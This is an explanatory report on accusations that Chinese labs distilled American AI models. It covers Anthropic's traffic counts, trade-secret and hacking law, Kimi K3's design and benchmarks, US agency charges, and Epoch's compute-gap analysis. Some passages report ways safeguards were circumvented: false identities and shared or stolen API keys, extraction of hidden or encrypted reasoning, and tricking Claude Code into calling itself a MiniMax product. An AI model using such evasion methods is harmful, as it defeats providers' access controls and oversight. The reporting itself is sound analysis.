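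The result for Alibaba casts some doubt on the method. Even the lower figure, 1.5 trillion tokens, is much more than a developer would normally use for fine-tuning. The average exchange was probably much shorter than Lambert assumed, and most of the text probably never reached a training set. An agent sends a new request at each step of a job, and each request usually repeats the record so far, so a job of a hundred steps counts as a hundred exchanges that contain mostly the same text. Developers also discard much of what they collect. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which support Anthropic's account in outline, write of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". Taken literally, that is closer to a thousand tokens per exchange. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than Olmo 3's fine-tuning set.

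### Whether it improved the finished models

Lambert doubted in February that distillation was a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, or that anyone could easily express its effect as months of lag. He wrote that working out how to use another model's answers is itself a research problem. He thought Chinese developers were probably very good at solving it, because they are short of chips. Producing training examples takes a lot of computing power, and a developer that buys them through an API is in effect renting an American company's chips. Getting access to a forbidden API is also far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors.

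One reply is that Anthropic counts only the traffic it has detected and can attribute to a company. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the think tank SCSP, makes this point and treats the figures as lower bounds. Lambert accepted it too, writing that nobody knew how much more the companies had taken from Claude unnoticed or from other American models. The objection is stronger now than when he wrote, because Alibaba's numbers jumped between June and September.

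Even if the reported totals understate how much Chinese developers use Claude, they could overstate how much of that traffic the developers used as training data. The totals may include requests that Moonshot passed on only to serve its customers, engineering work for Alibaba, and traffic from unrelated people who shared a reseller's accounts.

The counts also come from the company that says it was harmed, and nobody outside has been able to check them. Anthropic has long supported restricting chip exports to China. In February it wrote that the Chinese companies' progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models, so it doesn't show that the restrictions have failed. Anthropic's counts don't support so broad a claim. In September it added that in its own experiments distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected,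 and that the gains could extend to biology and hacking even when the examples contained little about either, but it did not give the results. On the other hand, admitting that rivals could copy its product was awkward for Anthropic while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Osmonb (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how defensible its lead was.

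The accused have said little about the details. Alibaba did not respond when reporters asked about the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime too. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US government's similar charges as having no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

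The timing of China's progress does not settle the matter either. According to SCSP's reading of an Epoch AI index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out. By November 2025 the gap had widened to about 9 points. Sokhansanj pointed out in July 2026 that DeepSeek was among the strongest Chinese developers, although Anthropic had detected far fewer exchanges from it than from the other two companies. The September 2026 figures weaken that argument for DeepSeek's later models, but it still has some force for V4, unless DeepSeek took much more before April than Anthropic noticed.

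### Why some developers distill more than others

The investor Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, including the three that Anthropic had accused in February. He concluded in Interconnected that they distill mainly because they lack good data. American developers buy training examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay software engineers and consultants to write and assess them. China has no comparable industry. One laboratory told Xu that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found their data too poor to be worth the money. China's large population does not help much, because the most useful text for a general model comes from the worldwide internet and skilled office work.

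Xu argued that this mattered most for independent companies like DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Laboratories inside large technology companies, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Xiaomi's MiMo, can use data from the rest of the business and need Claude less. He noted that Anthropic had not caught any of these in-house laboratories. Eight days later Anthropic's letter about Alibaba became public, and in September Anthropic accused Xiaomi too.

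Xu had allowed for this possibility, and his explanation still holds in a modified form. Alibaba has enormous amounts of shopping data and Xiaomi has data from its phones, but neither is a record of an expert agent repairing a large program. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reports that Alibaba was after software engineering and agentic reasoning. Xiaomi, which replayed its own customers' sessions through Claude, evidently had plenty of questions and wanted better answers. A large company can pay people to write those answers, so Xu may still be right that it would recover sooner if Anthropic managed to cut it off. But a company that supposedly needed distillation less ran the largest campaign Anthropic has found, so the amount a developer distills is a poor guide to how much it depends on distillation. Alibaba may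 have used Claude so heavily because it was cheap and convenient.

### Whether distillation is stealing

Google calls unauthorized distillation a form of intellectual property theft. Lambert objects in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that American developers do it too. When asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered "Partly." Terms of service generally forbid such distillation, but Lambert says only one prominent case of a company losing access was known before the Chinese cases. He would reserve "distillation" for the ordinary technique and call the tricks and false identities "jailbreaking or abuse".

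American law makes a similar distinction, as Sokhansanj explains. A trade secret is information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and Claude's ordinary answers don't fit that definition. The best precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, in which an appeals court allowed a claim against people who had copied life insurance quotes from a website in bulk. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of the underlying database to threaten its owner's business. Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling extends to distillation, because the case concerned a proprietary database and copied software code.

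He made an exception for distillers who obtained the full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence that any had. In September Anthropic alleged that some had done so. If Anthropic can prove this, its trade secret claim would be much stronger than it appeared in the summer, because it had deliberately hidden the reasoning and the developers had worked to get around its controls. No court has yet decided such a case.

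The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, covers people who enter a computer system without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that liability depends on whether someone was allowed into that part of the system, not on why they wanted the information. The ruling protects most people who merely break a website's terms, so a distiller with a valid account is probably safe under the Act. A distiller who uses someone else's access key is at greater risk. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records.

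The stolen keys that Anthropic described in September closely resemble that case, and "semi-lawful" is too generous a term for them. But it was the resellers who allegedly stole or bought the keys, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the developer knew. Alibaba would be the easiest of the seven to punish by other means because its shares trade in New York and it does business in the United States, as Anthropic reminded the senators.

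## Kimi K3 and the US government's charges

Moonshot, one of the seven companies that Anthropic accused, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later the White House alleged that Moonshot had built it with answers from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable public model. K3 is the strongest recent test of the substitution claim because it came close to the best American models on sale. Moonshot also published K3's weights and a 47-page technical report, so outsiders can examine at least part of its method.

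### What Moonshot built

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 104 billion on each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses less than half as many per token. K3 can take in a million tokens at once, which makes the amount of computation attention requires a serious problem.

In 69 of K3's 93 layers, Moonshot therefore replaced ordinary attention, whose memory grows with the text, with Kimi Delta Attention, which has a memory of fixed size. For each new token, the layer fades the memory slightly, checks which value the memory already returns for the token's key, and writes in a correction:

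new memory = faded memory + β × key × (new value − value already returned)

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to write. Because the layer writes only the difference, it can replace an outdated entry instead of adding another to it. A fixed-size memory loses detail, so in the other 24 layers Moonshot kept a version of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which can look up any earlier token.

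Another technique, Attention Residuals, changes how layers pass on their results. In an ordinary model, each layer adds its result to a running total that the next layer reads, and after 90 layers the early contributions are hard to pick out. Each layer in K3 instead reads a mixture of earlier results, weighted by relevance. Moonshot limited the overhead by grouping the 93 layers into eight blocks, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

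Almost every layer has 896 experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. DeepSeek balances the load across experts by adjusting their selection scores in fixed steps. Moonshot instead uses the distribution of each expert's scores to directly calculate the offset that would give that expert an equal share of tokens, about 1.8 percent.

Moonshot says these changes, together with better training methods and data, made training about 2.5 times as efficient as for its previous series, K2. At that rate, K3's methods would need 40 percent of the computing power that K2's needed to reach the same level of ability. But the figure includes gains from better data, so some of the improvement could come from training on answers from other companies' models.

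The design itself did not come from Fable. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that K3's released configuration has the same arrangement of attention layers as Kimi Linear, a Moonshot model with 48 billion parameters, though K3 is 58 times as large. Moonshot published Kimi Linear in October 2025, more than seven months before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Moonshot also took a lot from DeepSeek's published papers, including the starting point for its method of balancing experts.

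After pretraining, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine specialist models of its own, covering three fields at three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. During training and testing, it created 51.2 million small virtual computers for its agents to work in.

### How close K3 came

Moonshot AI admits in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and that users will notice the difference. The scores below come from the model card, also titled *Kimi K3*. Opus 4.8 is an older, less capable Claude model than Fable 5.

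| Test | What it measures | K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Software engineering | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 66.7 |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| SWE-Marathon | Very long software tasks | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 40.0 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| CritPt | Research-level physics | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
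| HLE, without tools | Expert knowledge and reasoning | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional tasks, Elo rating | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |
| AA-Briefcase | Office work by agents, Elo rating | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1354 |

Moonshot chose the tests and ran many of them itself, but the two Elo ratings come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) describes K3 as "very near the frontier at release" and notes that Moonshot did not price it as a cheap substitute.

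Some of K3's wins over Fable are doubtful. When Fable refuses a request under Anthropic's usage policy, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Moonshot's run of SWE-Marathon, this happened on 35 percent of tasks, which may account for K3's seven-point lead. But K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on all but two of the tests in Moonshot's table that both models took, including by 14.5 points on FrontierSWE.

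That result matters to the dispute over distillation because a model that only imitates another usually remains weaker than it. The campaigns that Anthropic reported mostly targeted the Opus series. If Opus models were the main models Moonshot distilled, much of K3's ability must have come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidates are its larger base model and its own reinforcement learning. The White House suggested Fable as another possible source.

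### The charges of July

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusation on X on July 22. "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable," he wrote, according to Chiacu's Reuters report. According to Quartz (2026), he also wrote that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch quickly between several routes to American models to avoid detection.

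CyberScoop noted that Kratsios did not explain how the government had learned this. The detail about an internal platform might have come from a source inside Moonshot, but an American company could also have inferred it from seeing traffic jump from one set of accounts to another. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence and pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

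The charge also does not fit well with a cable that the State Department sent to American embassies in April. In the cable, which Reuters saw, the department said that unauthorized distillation produces models that seem comparable "on select benchmarks" but lack the original's full performance. K3 did well on dozens of tests, including some run by outsiders. If the State Department was right about distillation, K3's results are a reason to think that Moonshot did much more than distill.

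In his other charge, Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He stated the access as fact but the purpose only as likely, and he did not say how many chips were involved or when. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese embassy immediately responded to Reuters.

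Even a few thousand GB300s would have made a large difference. Suppose that Moonshot pretrained K3 on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did with V4-Pro. By the six-operations rule, it would have needed

6 × 104 billion × 33 trillion = 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China, can perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, and each processor in a GB300 server about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. At a third of those speeds, finishing in 100 days would take about 48,000 H20s or 2,900 GB300 processors. Moonshot had access to some H20s, because it reported in K3's model card that it ran some of the model's tests on them. The card does not show how many H20s Moonshot had or which chips it used for training.

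Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security is formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot have had access to advanced American chips. In July, talks about adding Moonshot to the list of companies that need a licence to buy American technology were still preliminary. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also threatened sanctions over stolen intellectual property. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation as vital to open AI development. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests that this distinction could let the government punish Chinese companies without broadly restricting the open-weight models that American businesses use.

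### What the three agencies claimed

In a joint advisory issued on September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. The agencies write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of what the companies were doing. They also write that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train K2 and extracted "significant" data from Fable 5 to train K3, but they do not define "significant".

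The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They cite the campaigns' "sheer scale" and sophistication as evidence, but a large campaign can be a small part of a larger development effort. The agencies put the total for all six companies at billions of tokens, whereas DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro alone on 33 trillion. Fine-tuning data matters more per token than web pages do, so this comparison does not settle how much the answers helped. To support their claim, the agencies would have to show how much worse the models would be without those answers, which they don't try to do.

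The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. Buying data on that scale would have added little, since ten billion tokens cost $150,000 at Claude Sonnet 4.5's list price of $15 per million output tokens. That is less than 3 percent of DeepSeek's figure. Paying human experts to produce the same answers would have cost far more, which better supports the agencies' view that distillation saves Chinese companies money.

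The advisory is more persuasive about particular conduct. For example, the agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own software development and tried to trick the agent into treating itself as a MiniMax product. This broadly matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of Chinese developers using their models to do engineering work and produce data. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but they give readers no sample requests, account records or internal documents to check.

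### The problem with the dates

The agencies say that DeepSeek used 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12 American models came out after R1, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original version of either model.

DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for several updates, which could explain much of the discrepancy:

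| Model on the agencies' list | Released | First DeepSeek version it could plausibly have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 |
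| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI never sold models under those names, so the agencies probably meant the small versions of GPT-4.1, which came out in April 2025.

Later versions therefore make the list possible, but they don't fit the rest of what the agencies wrote. GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out after the stated period, which ends in mid-2025. The agencies also describe R1 as "released in early 2025", which refers to the original version. Either they got the period wrong or they combined evidence from different years without saying so.

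The list provides much less support in the case of the original R1 than its length suggests. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models, so they could not have supplied long reasoning traces for training R1. People suspected that R1 had learned to reason from the outputs of OpenAI's o1, but o1 is not on the list. The agencies' evidence is more relevant to DeepSeek's 2025 updates, including the one that some developers said was made using Gemini.

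The list for Moonshot has problems too. It includes GPT-3, a 2020 model that would be an odd choice for training K3, and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. It lists Nano Banana and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image separately, though they are the same Google model. More importantly, every model on it except Fable 5 dates from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic says that Moonshot collected answers from Claude between May and July 2026, yet the agencies list none of the Opus models that Anthropic had released since Opus 4.1.

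The agencies may have compiled most of the Moonshot list from information gathered in late 2025 and added the Fable claim from a newer source, perhaps the one behind Kratsios's post. If so, the September accusation doesn't confirm the July one.

### Eighteen days with Fable

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before K3, but for about half of that time nobody outside Anthropic could easily use it. According to the timeline in Agentpedia (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals three days after the launch and lifted the controls on June 30. UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* explains that the suspension affected every customer worldwide because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported the return of global access on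 July 1.

Moonshot could therefore have reached Fable through ordinary accounts for about three days in June and 15 in July. It would have paid more after July 7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that most subscriptions included Fable for up to half of their weekly usage until then, and that customers had to buy extra credits afterward. Distillers often share subscriptions to save money, so the change would have affected them directly.

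Moonshot also had to finish and test the model. It ran SWE-Marathon on a version of the tasks dated July 9 and had to complete dozens of other tests by July 16, so answers it collected in the second week of July would have come very late. Given this timeline, Lambert thinks in *How distillation is used today* that Fable "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though he says it could help future models.

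Moonshot could have collected enough data in 18 days. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges to Moonshot from May to July, an average of about 250,000 a day. At that rate, 18 days would give 4.5 million exchanges. If all of them had gone to Fable and each had contained 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, Moonshot would have had 4.5 to 45 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained about 20 billion.

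Fine-tuning K3 on that many tokens would also have been quick:

6 × 104 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²² operations

A thousand H20s running at a third of their theoretical speed could do that in about three days. But a pretraining run of this size takes months, and most of it must have been over before Fable came out.

The training that comes after fine-tuning poses a harder problem. If Moonshot had put Fable's reasoning into K3's fine-tuning data, it would have had to repeat much of that later work, including training the nine specialists and distilling them into one model. Data from June 9 to 12 left a month for this, which might have been enough for one or two fields. Data from July left hardly any time. Moonshot could instead have fine-tuned the nearly finished model on Fable's answers, but training a model to imitate text unlike its own can damage abilities it gained through reinforcement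 learning.

In the time available, Fable's answers could have improved K3's tone, how it presented results, or how it handled particular kinds of programming tasks. Moonshot could also have used Fable to grade answers, write practice tasks or find bugs in its training software. None of these uses would explain why K3 came within a few points of Fable on such a wide range of tests.

Lambert and the agencies could both be right. Moonshot may have collected a lot of data from Fable and even trained K3 on some of it, with little effect on the model. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, is more likely to have benefited from the data.

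Some of Moonshot's use of Fable was ordinary benchmarking. The company published Fable's scores on its in-house programming benchmark and on several long agent tests, and said that a third party had evaluated Fable for the launch comparison. Like DeepSeek's tests of OpenAI's models, this testing would have produced traffic that resembled distillation but did not train K3.

### When Kimi said it was Claude

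After the launch, one user found that K3 briefly identified itself as Claude when asked about the weather in New York, according to The AI Daily Brief. Lambert thinks Chinese models do this because their developers fine-tune them on Claude's outputs, including its reasoning. That explanation is probably stronger here than it was when DeepSeek-V3 identified itself as ChatGPT. Lambert sees the behavior as a sign of training on reasoning traces, which Anthropic hides, so a model is less likely to pick them up from web data than ordinary answers.

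Still, K3 could have picked up the name from the web. Or, if the user reached K3 through Moonshot's own service, Moonshot may have passed the request to Claude, as Anthropic says it did with other requests. People who run the published weights on their own computers can rule that out, and they can check whether the model calls itself Claude often enough to suggest a pattern in its training data. Even a clear pattern would not identify which Claude model the data came from, so it would not show that Moonshot used Fable.

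### OpenAI's charge and the Chinese reply

On September 30 OpenAI also made an accusation, saying it had disrupted a coordinated campaign to extract its models' reasoning and linking a core part of the campaign to Moonshot (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). Johnson reported that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI's API can give customers a model's hidden reasoning in encrypted form, so that they can send it back with the next request. The attackers presumably found a way to recover readable text without the key.

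OpenAI's description of the method suggests that somebody had obtained its reasoning traces, since OpenAI had little reason to advertise a weakness that didn't exist. Whether that was Moonshot is a separate question. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports the allegation that Moonshot was trying to improve its own models, but the allegation leaves open whether the answers went into K3, which had been finished for more than two months by then, or into a later model.

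China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges against Chinese companies as lacking "any actual evidence". In its translation of the statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calls it the first direct Chinese government response to the accusation about K3. CSET points out that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everyone does it. The ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accused the United States of a double standard.

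The ministry cited the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as a reason to doubt distillation, presumably because it leaves too little time to copy. Mahmood had argued that a steady gap between the two countries' models was a sign of distillation. Neither inference is reliable. A short interval is good evidence that Moonshot did not rely heavily on Fable, but it doesn't show whether Moonshot used older Claude and GPT models, which it could have done for months or years. A developer that continually trained on the outputs of whatever models were available could also release its own soon after the Americans.

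SCSP likewise warns in the October companion to its report on distillation that "convergence does not establish causation," because benchmark results cannot separate a developer's own progress from gains through distillation. Fable 5 scores 163 and K3 158 on the Epoch AI index that SCSP uses. SCSP's caution carries some weight because it favours stronger defences against distillation.

### What went into K3

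The evidence is strongest for Moonshot's own research. Anyone can inspect K3's architecture in the released files, trace much of it to Moonshot's earlier papers, and see what Moonshot borrowed from DeepSeek. Moonshot also says it ran a large programme of reinforcement learning with its own models as teachers. Outsiders can't verify this from the finished weights, but some training of this kind is the most natural explanation for K3's lead over Opus 4.8.

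Distillation probably helped too, since Anthropic attributes millions of exchanges to Moonshot, starting well before K3. Older models are much more plausible sources than Fable. A reasonable guess is that their answers saved Moonshot months of work and some money, and made K3 somewhat better at programming and long tasks. The public evidence is not enough to estimate distillation's contribution as a percentage, and it falls well short of showing that distillation was the core of the project.

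The largest unknown is how much foreign chips contributed to K3. If Moonshot trained K3 on a few thousand GB300s in Thailand, the chips may have contributed more than any American model's answers, because without them Moonshot might have had to build a much smaller model or spend far longer on training. If it used the Thai servers only for experiments or to run finished models, the chips contributed little to K3. The government has published nothing that shows which of these happened.

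Nobody has alleged that Moonshot stole weights. When Kratsios and the three agencies speak of theft, they mean collecting a model's answers, as do Anthropic and OpenAI. K3's published design makes it very unlikely that Moonshot just copied an American model, because weights work only in the architecture they were trained for. A developer could still train its own model on a stolen model's outputs, with full access to the stolen model's reasoning and probabilities, and the released files would not show it.

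On the available evidence, Moonshot got close to the best American models on sale without having their weights, so tighter security around Fable's weights would not have slowed it down. Better policing of accounts might have done so, and enforcing the chip rules might have slowed it down much more if the charge about Thailand is true.

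## Whether efficiency can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute

Chinese developers as a group have far fewer chips than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power, or compute, as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch asks whether a company with a tenth of the compute can keep up by using it more efficiently. The company could invent better methods than the leaders, copy the leaders' methods, or train on their models' answers.

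Epoch judges each approach by whether it helps the company with less compute proportionally more, because only then does it narrow the gap. Suppose one company has 10 units of compute and another has 1. A method that doubles the value of every unit gives them the equivalent of 20 and 2, which is still a tenfold gap. A method that triples the value of the second company's unit and does nothing for the first gives them the equivalent of 10 and 3.

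### Inventing, copying and distilling

Of the three, only invention can put the poorer company ahead. A shortage of chips is a good reason to look for savings, and a small company can more easily risk an untested design because a failed training run costs it much less. Epoch still expects the richer companies to invent faster. Experiments take a lot of compute, for instance to check that a method still works at a larger scale. Some inventions, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, also save more compute in larger training runs. The richer companies also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

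Copying can be quick. In Epoch's best-documented example, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design came close to reproducing the Google DeepMind protein-folding program within seven months. By Epoch's estimates, the copy used about half as much compute and scored 80 percent on a standard test, compared with 90 percent for the original. Epoch has also heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

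A company that copies a method still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend heavily on experiments, which suggests that copying has not spared them most of the research. The leaders copy too, by reading published papers and hiring researchers from smaller companies. Epoch doubts that copying helps companies with less compute enough to offset a tenfold shortage.

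Distillation does best on Epoch's test, because the company with the strongest model has no stronger one to learn from. How much compute it saves is uncertain. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the students reached scores on a science test that would otherwise have taken several times as much pretraining compute. On a mathematics test the saving was more than a hundredfold. Such a large difference between two tests suggests that neither is a good guide to general ability, so Epoch looked for broader evidence:

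- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit.
- OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

From this, Epoch makes a "weak" guess that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. The guess may overstate the savings for Chinese developers, because OpenAI had full access to the teacher models for its mini models. Savings in tokens or parameters also don't always mean equal savings in compute. Epoch adds that distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

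Epoch thinks companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole shortage, but does not rule it out. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the answer.

### Published methods help both sides

By Epoch's test, DeepSeek's savings closed less of the gap than they first appeared to, because DeepSeek published its methods and an American company can use them on ten times as many chips. According to mtslive, in *America First*, several techniques that Chinese laboratories pioneered have become central to American models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models.

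When DeepSeek finds a way to halve the cost of training, it gains on American companies only until they adopt the method. They can read exactly how DeepSeek balances work among the experts in its models, but they keep many of their own methods secret, so DeepSeek often has to guess how OpenAI solved a similar problem.

Some methods favour the side with less compute even after they are published. DeepSeek worked hard to reduce the effect of the slow connections between its H800 chips, and a company with faster connections gains less from that work. Chinese developers also benefit from one another's papers, as Moonshot did from DeepSeek's. Publication can therefore bring several Chinese companies up to the level of the best one without bringing any of them much closer to the American leaders.

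### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measuring how far behind Chinese developers are requires comparing models released years apart. No single benchmark is suitable, because old ones become too easy and weak models fail nearly everything on new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method examiners use to compare students who took different exams. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains the method.

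Each model has one unknown number, its capability. Each benchmark has two, a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50 percent, and the slope is how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch's software finds the set of numbers that best fits all the known scores at once. A model does not need a score on every test, and nobody has to decide by hand how much each test counts.

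GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, GPT-5 would be expected to get 50 percent. A model with a capability of 158 would get 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69 percent.

The index also shows how well a company can do with much less compute. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 11 times as many. K2.5 scored 148, almost as high as GPT-5, so Moonshot nearly made up for the shortage, but only after a delay of almost six months. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scored 154.

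This example is limited evidence, because Epoch calls its estimate for GPT-5 speculative and other companies' training runs show only a loose relationship between compute and ability. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, about 100 times as many as Alibaba used for a Qwen model released the same month, but Grok 4 scored less than two points higher.

### The measured lags

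Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, the figure Mahmood cited, with a range of four to 14 months. For open-weight models, Epoch found a lag of four months since January 2026. That equals about 8 ECI points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two figures differ mainly because they cover different periods.

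*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) gives the newest measurements, using an Artificial Analysis index that keeps a common scale over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first public closed model with at least the same score and counts the days between the two. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon is not short of chips, so a lack of compute cannot be the only reason a developer falls behind.

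Other measures give different results, even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb) found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had a lag of only 2.2 months on Artificial Analysis's main index. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated a lag of about eight months, and DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months.

| Model | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
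| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 months | yaroslavvb |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days | Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 3 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days | Raschka |

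### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmarks matters most. When K3 came out, 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's main index consisted of agent tasks and short programming problems, which Chinese models do well on. Moonshot's 35 published benchmarks for K3 had a similar emphasis. According to scaling01, they included no serious mathematics tests and none on hacking, biology or chemistry. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) cites K3's win over Fable 5 in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) as evidence. But K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, Epoch's hard mathematics benchmark.

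The Decoder reports that K3 also trails American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, although CAISI based its estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. A rival can therefore nearly match American models at programming but be much further behind at hacking, which worries governments more.

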